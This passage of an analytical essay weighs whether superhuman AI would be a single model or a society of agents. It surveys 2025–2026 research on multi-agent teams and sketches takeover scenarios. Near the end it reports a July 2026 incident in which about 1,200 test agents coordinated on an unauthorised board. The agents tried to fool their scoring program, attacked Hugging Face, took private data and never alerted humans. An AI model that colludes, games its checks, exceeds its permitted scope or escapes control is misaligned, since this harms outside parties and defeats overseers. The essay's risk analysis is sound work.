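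Suppose an office manager wants 100 boxes of paperclips. One agent always orders 110. Its squared error is 100, all of it bias, because the agent consistently orders too many. Another agent orders 90 boxes half the time and 110 the other half. Its squared error is also 100, but all of it is variance, because the average order is right. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

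They measured it on multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, on programming tasks and on questions about AI safety. The models included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, two small reasoning models from OpenAI and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. Each model usually answered every question at least 30 times. In every setting, the errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because harder questions need more reasoning, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were clearly more incoherent.

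The effect of model size was mixed. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Another test used small models trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

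Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This counts against the single-agent view, but less than it may appear to. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model improves. If a model's squared bias falls from 4 to 1 and its variance from 4 to 2, its total error falls from 8 to 3, but its incoherence rises from 50% to 67%. The tasks also had clear right answers that matched what the models were trained to do, and Hägele and colleagues warn that bias could dominate in capable models if developers reward the wrong thing. Finally, the models tested were from 2025 and could not work alone for nearly as long as later ones.

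The two studies also conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Mazeika and colleagues combined repeated answers before checking for consistency, which removes much of the variation that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure. A model could have stable preferences on average and still act erratically on any one occasion.

If so, averaging should help. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. For example, if squared bias is 1 and variance is 3, three quarters of the error is incoherent. Averaging 32 answers cuts the variance to about 0.09 and the incoherent share to 9%. Hägele and colleagues point out that this is rarely practical for actions in the world, because an agent can't undo an email and send it again. It could still compare 32 drafts before it sends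 one. Such an agent would use many instances, but only to cancel out one another's random errors.

### Voices inside one model

Defenders of the civilisation claim can accept that a single model might become an effective agent, but reply that such a model contains a society. The idea goes back to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described the mind as a large collection of simple processes, which he called agents. A child stacking blocks might use one agent to find a block, another to grasp it and another to put it in place. Intelligence comes from the way these agents work together, and none of them is intelligent on its own. Because the members of Minsky's society are not themselves minds, it gives the civilisation claim less support than its name suggests.

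*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) claims that reasoning models produce something resembling a conversation. These are language models that write out a long series of steps before they answer. The researchers gave 8,262 problems to two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models, including some built from the same base models. Another AI model then read the reasoning and counted four signs of dialogue: questions followed by answers, changes of perspective, conflicts between perspectives and attempts to reconcile them.

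After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to contain questions and answers, 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective and 19 points more likely to contain a reconciliation. The AI judge also divided the text among different "voices" and described their personalities. In one chemistry problem it found five, including a sceptic who kept checking assumptions. To test whether the judge could do this reliably, the researchers gave it transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names. It estimated the number of speakers well, and assigned 82% of the words to the correct speaker when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four.

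That test shows that the judge can separate real speakers, but it doesn't rule out that the judge also finds several speakers where there is only one. The judge's instructions counted phrases such as "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict between perspectives, but people also say this to themselves when they spot a mistake in their sums.

An intervention gives better evidence that the dialogue affects performance. Kim, Lai and colleagues broke down the internal activity of a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 into 32,768 components. They picked one that tends to be active when someone in a conversation expresses surprise, as with the word "Oh!". They then strengthened it while the model solved puzzles that involve reaching a target number with simple arithmetic, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Over 1,024 puzzles, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all four signs of dialogue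 became more common. When they pushed the component in the opposite direction, the signs became rarer and accuracy fell to 23.8%.

Doubling a model's accuracy with one component is a striking result, but it is hard to interpret. The model also checked its results nearly six more times per puzzle. A statistical analysis attributed about a fifth of the gain to checking and similar habits, and the rest to a direct effect of the component. Surprise may simply prompt a model to check again, whether or not anything like a second speaker is involved. Suppressing the component lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points, so most of the model's original ability did not depend on it.

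Training experiments suggest that dialogue can also help a model learn. A small Qwen model rewarded only for correct, properly formatted answers began to ask itself questions and disagree with itself more often. Kim, Lai and colleagues also prepared some models with examples of dialogue and others with examples of a single voice. After 40 rounds of training, the Qwen model prepared with dialogue was right 38% of the time and the one prepared with a single voice 28%. For a small Llama model, the figures after 150 rounds were 40% and 18%. The unprepared Qwen model eventually caught up with the one prepared with dialogue.

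Evans and colleagues cite this work as evidence that reasoning is a social process even inside one mind, and write of a society "debating inside every reasoning model". Evans and Agüera y Arcas helped to write both papers, but the study itself leaves open whether the text records a group or one mind imagining a group.

The tests for separate minds, which are private information, separate goals and the ability to refuse, favour one mind. All the voices appear in the same text, and the model can draw on everything it has already written whenever it adds a word, so the sceptical voice can't hide anything from the voice it criticises. Training rewarded the model for the final answer, so no voice gained anything by winning an argument. No voice could refuse to take part, because the same parameters produce them all. The voices are like the two sides in a game of Go that AlphaGo Zero plays against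 itself, where a single player makes the moves for both sides and the rivalry improves the result.

This verdict would change if researchers found, for example, that some part of a model kept information from the rest or worked for an outcome that the other parts opposed. Until then, the study supports a smaller but useful claim, that a single model reasons better when it questions itself.

### Four routes to superintelligence

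Genewein and colleagues set a standard for superintelligence that is close to the hardest one for outperforming humanity. The system would have to do better, across virtually all tasks, than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. It would also have to be perhaps ten times as fast.

If 10,000 experts each work 2,000 hours a year, ten years of their work comes to 200 million hours, which is 12.5 million times a horizon of 16 hours. The horizon would have to double nearly 24 times to cover it. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that a stricter version of METR's measure was doubling about every four months, and at that rate 24 doublings would take about eight years. This calculation is a weak basis for a forecast, because trends can end and METR's method relies on timing a person who can do the task,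 whereas nobody could do this one alone.

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, only one of which is about groups. They expect developers to pursue all four in parallel.

| Route | What would change | Whether the result must be many agents |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | More computation and data, larger models or more instances | No |
| New designs | A different way to build or train AI | No |
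| Group agents | Many AIs divide up the work, by plan or through a market | Yes, though they could be copies with one goal |
| Recursive improvement | AI speeds up research on AI | No, though specialised groups could help |

The routes overlap. One way to scale is to run millions or billions of human-level instances at high speed, and Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that this would amount to superintelligence. They set a high bar for superintelligence partly to avoid having to distinguish individuals from collectives, and they allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances.

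They also leave open whether AI societies would look like human ones. Human organisations need layers of management because people communicate slowly, but an AI chief executive could in principle talk to every employee. The result might be a huge collective of similar agents that share what they learn and cooperate almost completely, or a market of very different specialists. Genewein and colleagues think that groups of AI agents today often gain more from working in parallel than from specialising, and that nobody yet knows how much more intelligent a group of instances of one language model can become than its members.

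## What happens when teams of AI agents are tested against one

Researchers can partly measure by experiment how much more a group of AI agents can do than its members can alone, and since 2025 they have often tested teams against single agents. A fair test gives both sides the same model, tools and compute budget.

The computing budget matters because extra computation can look like teamwork. If a computer can recognise a correct solution, ten agents that don't communicate will usually beat one agent that tries once, because they make more attempts. One agent making ten independent attempts would do equally well and use the same number of tokens.

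Researchers also have to decide how to measure the resources each side uses. Some give the team and the single agent equal numbers of tokens, while others equalise model calls, rounds of reasoning, running time or money. A team can match a single agent on one of these measures and use several times as much on another.

### A research team and its tokens

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product that answers questions by searching the web. A lead agent plans the search and starts subagents, typically three to five, which work at the same time. Each subagent has its own context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. The subagent reads what it finds and sends a condensed report to the lead agent.

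On Anthropic's internal research test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by the larger Claude Opus 4 outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

Anthropic says teams do better mainly because they use more tokens. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts online, token use by itself explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% gain came from a different test, so the 80% figure can't be applied to it. But Anthropic also reports that single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. A single agent with four times its usual token budget might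 have closed much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it, because it would have had to fit everything it read into one context window.

Using a better model can also improve results more than using more tokens. Switching from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 produced a larger improvement than doubling the tokens available to Sonnet 3.7.

The post applies the idea that ability belongs to the group to software, comparing its agents to human societies, which have become vastly more capable through coordination while individuals changed much less. But Anthropic limits this idea to work that divides well. It says that teams are poorly suited to tasks where every agent needs the same context or the parts depend heavily on one another, and that this includes most programming. Early versions of the system started 50 subagents for simple questions, and subagents with vague instructions repeated one another's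 searches.

### Equal numbers of thinking tokens

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single agent and each team the same limit on thinking tokens, which a model spends on reasoning before it answers. The questions required chaining several facts, such as finding a film's director, then the director's birthplace, then the river that runs through it. They tested four models from three families and five kinds of team.

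In a sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps, a worker handles each step and passes its result on, and a final agent writes the answer. In a debate, two agents answer separately and criticise each other before a third agent decides. In an ensemble, several agents answer separately and a judge picks one. The table gives the average share of correct answers across all the models and both sets of questions.

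| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With only 100 tokens, neither the single agent nor the teams could reason usefully. With 500 or more, the single agent had the highest average and usually used fewer tokens than the teams. But its lead over the best teams almost disappeared at the largest budgets, and debate often did best on the harder questions with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results favour a single agent as the default choice, though it doesn't always win.

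Tran and Kiela explain the pattern with a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent has in its context, and M a message that somebody writes using only C. Then

$$I(Y;C)\ \ge\ I(Y;M)$$

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose the answer is one of eight equally likely cities, and an agent's notes contain three yes-or-no clues that together leave only one. If the agent passes on two of the clues, its colleague has two cities left and can only guess between them. If it passes on all three, its colleague knows as much as it does, but no more. So a message can lose information about the answer but can't add any.

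An agent that has all of C could write the message itself and then use it exactly as the recipient would, so its lowest possible error rate can't be higher than the recipient's.

But the inequality describes an ideal reader who draws every possible conclusion from the notes, while real models need computation to reach conclusions. Someone who knows the axioms of geometry already has, in this sense, all the information in every theorem, but would still find a proof useful. Similarly, a message that contains a finished piece of reasoning adds no information, but it can save a great deal of computation.

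The argument also assumes that the single agent has the whole context. *PACE* (2026), an analysis of why teams of language models sometimes do better, notes that the limit applies in practice only if the reasoning budget is fixed and the single agent doesn't get worse as its context grows. Teams can get around it when a task needs separate contexts or tools that run in parallel. If ten subagents search ten archives, their messages contain information that was never in the lead agent's context. Anthropic's board-member example is like this, so its result is compatible with Tran and Kiela's.

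Tran and Kiela tested the point about long or messy contexts by damaging the text given to a Qwen model. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random words, the single agent still beat the sequential team. At 70%, the team was clearly better, perhaps because working in separate steps helped to filter out the nonsense. When they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. A team therefore seems to help most when a single agent would have trouble telling good information from bad.

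Their error analysis shows another possible use for teams. On 1,175 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 389 times alone and 337 times as a sequential team, but the team was right on 72 questions that the single agent got wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would get 461 right, or 39% compared with the single agent's 33%. So organising the same model differently changes some of its mistakes, but picking the right answer is still as hard as it was for groups of different models.

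These experiments used relatively old models, with text only and no tools. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that act in an environment. When both made the same number of model calls, a team with a planner did not beat a single agent. When the researchers allowed the team two to three times as much computation, both scored 0.739.

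### Work that divides and work that does not

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison and covers a wider range of work. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, for a total of 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of small team. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. In the second, a manager assigned and checked the work. In the third, the agents debated as equals. In the fourth, there was a manager, but the other agents could also communicate with each other.

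The researchers gave every arrangement the same tools, instructions and maximum total number of reasoning rounds, so each team member had fewer rounds than an agent working alone. They estimated that teams still needed between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens to reach the same performance. The table gives the single agents' average score and the percentage by which the best and worst kinds of team scored above or below it.

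| Tasks | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Typing commands to run a computer | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

On average, across all the teams and tasks, teams scored 0.3% lower than a single agent, but results varied widely. In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while another looked for news about regulation and a third studied the effect on operations. A manager then combined their findings, and the average score rose to 63.1%, from 34.9% for a single agent.

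The Minecraft tasks required agents to make objects in a fixed order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A team with a manager assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, leaving the only necessary work to a third. The recipe took one step to find, and every agent could already see the inventory. Under Amdahl's law, extra workers can't speed up work that has to happen in order, but here they also hurt performance by using up part of a fixed budget.

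Kim, Gu and colleagues found that extra agents usually stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks, because there is less room to improve but just as much coordination overhead. This is only a rule of thumb. Single agents scored well above 45% on the office tasks, yet debating teams did slightly better. Teams barely helped with the computer commands, even though single agents scored only 34.4%. On data it had not seen, the statistical model behind the threshold explained just 37% of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of cases.

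If the threshold is roughly right, teams like today's will lose their advantage on any given task as models improve. But developers can move on to harder tasks, and a project that could outperform humanity would presumably be very hard for any single agent.

Teams can still do well on some tasks that require long chains of steps. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), which reviews both sides of this dispute, cites a proof that a team's relative advantage over one agent can grow without limit as a task gets deeper. It also cites an experiment in which researchers completed a million-step task without a mistake by giving each step to a model as a separate small problem.

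An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps has practically no chance of completing a million steps without one. Suppose instead that nine instances answer each step separately and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 80 million steps, so the chance of any mistake in a million steps is only about 1.2%. The method works only for tasks that can be split into small steps that an instance can do without knowing the full history.

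It also fails if the instances make the same mistakes, as copies of a model often do. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* accounts for this. Suppose an instance fails 10% of the time, and 30% of those failures affect every instance at once. Adding more instances then can't bring the failure rate below 3%. Enough instances will still beat a single agent that thinks for longer if that agent's failure rate never gets below 5%, but not if it can get down to 2%.

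The million-step task shows that many instances can be far more reliable than one, but none of them has to be a separate mind. Each instance solves one small problem and has no goal beyond it, and an ordinary program could decide what happens next.

### How teams go wrong

A team of AI agents can fail even at a task that suits a team. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied records of 1,642 runs by seven popular multi-agent systems on programming, mathematics and general tasks. The systems' failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. Six experts read 150 of the records and identified 14 kinds of failure. After checking that an AI model mostly agreed with the experts, the researchers used it to label the whole collection.

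About 44% of the failures were problems with the system's design, such as agents not following their instructions, repeating steps or failing to stop when they should. Another 32% came from poor coordination between agents, and 24% from missing or faulty checks on the finished work.

In one example of poor coordination, a supervisor asked another agent to log in to a phone app with an email address. The second agent had the app's instructions, which required a phone number, but it never mentioned this. The supervisor didn't ask, and the login kept failing. Keeping information from a colleague is one sign of a separate mind, but the agent had nothing to gain from doing so, and two people with exactly the same goal could communicate just as badly.

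Changing how the agents were organised sometimes helped. In ChatDev, a system that imitates a software company, an agent playing the chief product officer could end a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. When Cemri and colleagues gave the chief executive the final say, the success rate rose by 9.4%. They argue, in a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), that better models won't remove all of these failures, because a badly structured organisation can fail even if its members are capable.

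That conclusion may be too strong for later systems. Most of the records came from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were worse at following instructions than their successors. A single agent can also repeat steps or skip its checks, and the failure rates alone don't show how often a single agent would have made these mistakes on the same tasks. The study is better evidence about what a society of agents would have to do well than about whether it would outperform a single agent.

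### Two million agents on a social network

If societies become intelligent simply by growing, the effect should be visible on MoltBook, a social network with more than two million AI agents. The agents post, comment and vote, and nobody scripts their conversations. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) added their own agents, which looked like ordinary members, and had them post problems with known answers without telling the other agents that this was a test.

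The hardest problems were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic fields. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% of them correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. On MoltBook, at least one comment contained the right answer for 0.19% of the questions, mainly because 98.4% of the posts got no comments.

Only 35 questions received a comment. The commenters found the right answer to four of them, while GPT-5.2 answered five of the same questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered seven. These differences are too small to show much about how well agents reason together. But the discussions as a whole reached the right answer only three times, so they did not improve on the best individual comments.

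An easier test spread the facts for a school arithmetic problem over several comments for an agent to combine. Of 103 such posts, 93 got no comments from other members. The other 10 got 12 attempted answers, of which 11 were right. In the easiest test, agents only had to read the last number in a discussion and write the next one. Of 50 posts, 35 got no reply. The other 15 got 17 replies, of which only 6 continued the sequence correctly.

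The two million agents could evidently combine information, but they rarely tried. Agents that don't read one another's posts are not much of a society, however capable each one is. Li and colleagues conclude that size alone does not produce collective intelligence, and their results support this well.

The experiment can't show what a well-designed society would do, because no agent on MoltBook had the job of answering the questions or was rewarded for a correct answer. A difficult chemistry question on a human social network would probably get few useful replies too, even though humans have organised chemistry departments that can answer such questions. The comparison also didn't use equal amounts of computation, since the single models had to attempt every question, while the agents on MoltBook spent almost no computation on most of them.

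### Many small teams

The best evidence for teams comes from an experiment that gave them a shared goal and a way to communicate. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 12 long tasks, including speeding up programs for AI chips, writing mathematical proofs that software can check and finding ways to attack a web browser. Each task had a program that scored every attempt. The agents all ran the same fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, for 12 hours.

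The researchers compared 100 agents working separately, as one large team, and as ten teams of ten. Team members shared a forum where they could post and read notes, but they had no manager or assigned roles. In each case, only the best solution counted.

Ten teams of ten AI agents beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their average score was 27% higher. On the proof-writing task, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100, while the best separate agent scored 19.0. The ten small teams also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks on which it was tested, by 8% to 30%.

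A simple formula explains most of this. Suppose teams of size k have an average score of μ and their scores vary by a typical amount σ. With B agents in total, there are B/k teams, and the best of them should score about

$$\mu_k+\sigma_k\sqrt{2\ln(B/k)}$$

The first term rises with the quality of the teams, and the second with the number of teams to choose from. The square root is accurate only for large numbers of teams, so this example uses exact values. On a task of classifying the nodes of a network, separate agents averaged 52.1 with a spread of 11.8. The best of 100 should be about 2.5 spreads above the average, or 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a spread of 8.5, and the best of ten teams should be about 1.5 spreads above the average, or 92. If all 100 agents form a single team, there are no other teams to choose from, so the expected score is the average for a team of that size.

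The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but they often did not. On 9 of the 12 tasks, it still correctly predicted whether the ten teams or the 100 separate agents would win.

Sharing notes improved results. On the network task, a team of ten averaged 79.0, while the best of ten agents that worked separately averaged 69.1. Both setups used ten agents for the same time, so extra attempts can't explain the gap. Eight of the 12 tasks showed the same pattern.

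Giving one agent more time did not produce the same gain. On the network task, an agent's average score rose only from 52.0 after 6 hours to 52.7 after 12. Two agents that shared notes for 6 hours each used the same total time and scored about 5 points higher. Giving a single agent as much total time as a team is therefore not enough to make it competitive if it can't use that time well. This might change with models that handle long tasks better. Wang and colleagues also found that teams of a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gained less on tasks that were easy for it.

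They also compared teams of the small model with five agents running OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, at equal total cost. The small model's teams did better on four of eight tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to get similar scores each time, so running it again added little. Cheap teams can sometimes make up for a weaker model, but only where a scoring program can pick out the best result. Without such a program, the second term in the formula disappears, or at least shrinks to whatever a judge can recover.

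On all four tasks, a single team of 100 agents scored lower than a single team of 64. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which large groups settled on one solution and stopped exploring, as Zollman's well-connected scientists also do. Coordination overhead can appear in much smaller teams. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents each used the fewest tokens to develop an application in groups of about eight. In larger groups, total token use rose faster than the number of agents.

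The best way to organise a team seems to depend on the work. In Kim and Gu's experiments, teams with a manager did best at financial analysis, but Wang and colleagues' teams did worse when one agent assigned the work.

The most important detail for the civilisation claim is that every agent in these teams was a copy of one model, with the same goal as its teammates. The ten teams competed only in that a program kept the best result, so none of them needed to have the others' failure as a goal. The experiment supports splitting up the work and keeping groups partly separate, but it used neither different kinds of mind nor conflicting interests.

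### Results without a control group

The most impressive results of 2026 are harder to interpret because nobody ran a matched comparison between a team of agents and a single agent. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Google's AI co-mathematician, a system of several agents, scored 48% in May 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September. Epoch AI corrected the set between the two tests, so the systems did not face the same problems.

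They also used different models, so the gap doesn't show that one agent is better than several. Astra's score would be evidence for a lone agent only if the run used just one, since a developer can let a model make many attempts in parallel and submit a single answer. Even then, the fairest conclusion would be that using a newer model can matter more than how an older one is organised, as Anthropic found when it upgraded Claude Sonnet.

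In July 2026, one engineer used about 50 AI workflows to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Porting a program means rewriting it for another language or system. This job suits many agents because they can work on different files and compare the new program's behaviour with the old one's. The port shows that a large group of agents can do this work when one person sets the goal, even though Anthropic warned in 2025 that most programming is hard to divide among agents. It doesn't show that the work needs a large group, because nobody gave a single agent the same budget and more time.

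## What each answer would mean for catastrophic risk

In the Bun project, a person chose the goal and the agents had no reason to want anything else. Discussions of catastrophe are about AIs with goals that people did not choose or cannot control. Some writers find it reassuring to think that such an AI would have to be a society. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. If only a civilisation could outperform humanity, an AI that did so would have to grow into one, slowly and where people could see it.
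2. Its many members would want different things, so it would have no single goal to pursue at everyone else's expense.
3. The members would have to trust one another, so they would develop rules against cheating and violence.
4. People could be members too, and the rules would protect them.

Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, a newsletter article from late 2023, reaches a similar conclusion from Hayek's point about scattered knowledge. The article accepts that computers may eventually surpass people at almost every mental task, but denies that a single system could do so quickly enough to take over. Rocket and chip companies each know their own field, so each industry would have its own best AI, and armies would not share their knowledge with a rogue one. New inventions would also take years of trial and error, with a lot of human help. The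 article therefore expects an economy "not too different from the one we have now".

Later language models count against part of this, because a single model can now be good at law, mathematics and programming. Bostrom also addressed trial and error in his interview with the newsletter. He said a cleverer designer could choose designs that work despite uncertainty, much as Lego bricks fit together without anyone measuring them. This might reduce the need for human help, but nobody knows by how much.

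### How soon a population of AIs could appear

A human civilisation grows slowly because people take decades to raise and educate, but a developer can copy a trained model almost immediately. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky argued that AIs could defeat all of humanity combined even if none was cleverer than a skilled person. He accepted that numbers matter and estimated how many AIs there might be.

He imagined that someone trains a model around 2036 that can do anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer. Training takes far more computation than running the finished model. He used figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates AI's computing needs partly by comparison with the brain. Training would take about 10³⁰ calculations, and one copy would need about 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computation used for training could then run the model for

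$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}}=10^{16}\ \text{seconds}\approx 320\ \text{million years}$$

Roughly 300 million copies could work for a year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population, and more than a thousand times as many people as worked for Google or Intel. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and he thought there might soon be billions of them.

One reader objected that the developer might have spent its whole budget on training. Karnofsky replied that a company that could raise that much money for a speculative project could probably raise as much again once the project had worked.

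Four years later, NVIDIA's figures imply that one Rubin chip can do about 35 quadrillion simple calculations a second. On Karnofsky's assumptions, one chip could run 350 copies, and about 900,000 chips could train the model in a year. Real programs would get less out of each chip, because they use only part of its top speed and may need more precise arithmetic. Models also now reason at length before they answer, so matching a person's output could take much more computation than he assumed. If it took a hundred times as much, those 900,000 chips could run about 3 million copies, still over ten times Google's workforce in 2022.

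Companies can already run AI on a comparable scale, although current models can't do everything a remote worker can. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI let three outside investigators use up to 400 million tokens a minute. A person reads perhaps 300 tokens a minute, so it would take more than a million people to read that many tokens in the same time.

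The copies would not make discoveries as quickly as 300 million different scientists, because they would share mistakes and some work has to happen in order. But many of the activities that worried Karnofsky can easily be divided among copies, such as earning money, recruiting human helpers and looking for weaknesses in computer systems. A society of AIs could therefore appear soon after training finished. The slow part would be building the chips and data centres, which companies are doing anyway for commercial reasons.

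Karnofsky expected some warning signs, but he compared the situation to a revolution, in which people can start fighting suddenly once they see a chance of winning. A reader replied that civil wars divide people, while nearly everyone would have a reason to unite against an AI takeover. The reader admitted that humanity has not always united against global problems.

### Harm that takes fewer minds

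The reassuring argument also assumes that an AI would have to outperform humanity before it could cause a catastrophe. To cause an epidemic, an AI would need only a few of the abilities required to outperform everyone together at farming, medicine, chip-making and everything else. Defenders also have to stop every attack. If each attack has a 1% chance of success and the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 63%.

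Karnofsky also considered a world in which people deliberately run very few human-level AIs. He thought one of them might still escape, copy itself onto other computers, find human allies and grow from there. In Bostrom's terms, this AI would have the indirect reach of a society, because it could build one. The AI that finally outperformed humanity would then be a civilisation, as the claim says, but people would already have lost control of the AI that built it.

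An AI's dependence on people would offer them some protection. An AI that needed humans to mine quartz, for example, would have a reason to keep them alive until it could replace them. But it could still harm a great many people or seize power over them, and it would not have that reason if it did not care about its own survival.

### Whether many AIs would have many goals

A society of AIs might have few distinct goals, even if it had many members. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo imagined a future with one to five leading companies, each running a million copies of its one to three top models. He counts this as about ten minds, because the copies of a model share its values. He adds that nobody currently gets to choose those values, because nobody has worked out how to give an AI the intended ones.

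Kokotajlo counts all copies of a model as one mind, but some writers expect copies to have conflicts of interest too. They argue that people fail to cooperate because of their incentives, and that intelligence can make this worse by helping them see when they would gain by letting others down. Developers mostly train each instance to succeed at its own task, so it may have no reason to care about another instance's task. Brilliant copies in a data centre might then have the same disputes as brilliant people. Developers could try to make copies identify with one another, but an outsider might then manipulate them by posing as a copy.

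There was little evidence about how large numbers of copies of an AI behave when they can communicate freely, but an accident in July 2026 provided some.

### A message board for 1,200 agents

OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks and intended them to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them began communicating through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. In five days they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal research model and the rest of GPT-5.6 Sol.

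The agents had different tasks but a common interest. Mistakes in the test made many of the tasks impossible, so the agents given those tasks wanted a way to fool the scoring program that would work for all of them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scoring worked.

The agents organised themselves quickly. One gave out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced to it. Agents set up mailboxes, appointed owners for shared resources and used words such as "hold" and "veto" to stop one another from interfering. After some accidentally impersonated others, a few began to sign their messages cryptographically. METR thinks the agents reached several milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached.

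But their coordination was often poor. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. The agents also spent days trying to defeat a check on their methods that OpenAI had never implemented. They had inferred its existence from a research paper about the test. This is what one would expect from copies that share their mistakes.

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time of the attack joined it. About 500 of the agents that had used the board did not join, but this is weak evidence that copies disagree as people do. At most 53 of them were active at the time, and many of the rest had probably stopped running before the attack began. METR describes one clear refusal, by an agent that recognised the activity as malicious and kept away. Many others recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on. At most six agents considered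 alerting a human, and none did.

The agents' reasons somewhat support the view that copies have conflicting interests. METR had an AI label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI labelled 97 as interested in the scoring program and only 21 as mentioning helping other agents. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully.

But METR also noticed very little bargaining and no real free-riding. Agents shared discoveries that didn't improve their own scores, and some ran experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks. Several of these volunteers believed they had already lost their chance of passing. One agent that had promised to run such an experiment tried to put it off for two hours, and another pressed it to keep its word.

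The copies had interests of their own but cooperated far more readily than strangers usually do, much as Wei Dai expected when he argued that AGIs would coordinate easily. Copies might cooperate less if their tasks put them in direct competition. Training may also have made them more cooperative, since one researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases.

The incident also bears on whether people would notice a society of AIs forming, because people could see that something was happening well before they understood it. On 4 July, an earlier wave of agent activity caused an outage, and OpenAI investigated and erased the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were using new boards about a day later. The investigators then had about 1,300 records to read, many of them millions of tokens long. They had to give most of the reading to AI agents,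 which produced over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time.

Knowledge scattered among private owners keeps AIs separate only while those owners can protect it, which makes it a weaker barrier than the newsletter article suggests. During the attack, the agents got into some of Hugging Face's private databases and posted what they found for the other agents to use.

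### Whether trust among AIs would protect people

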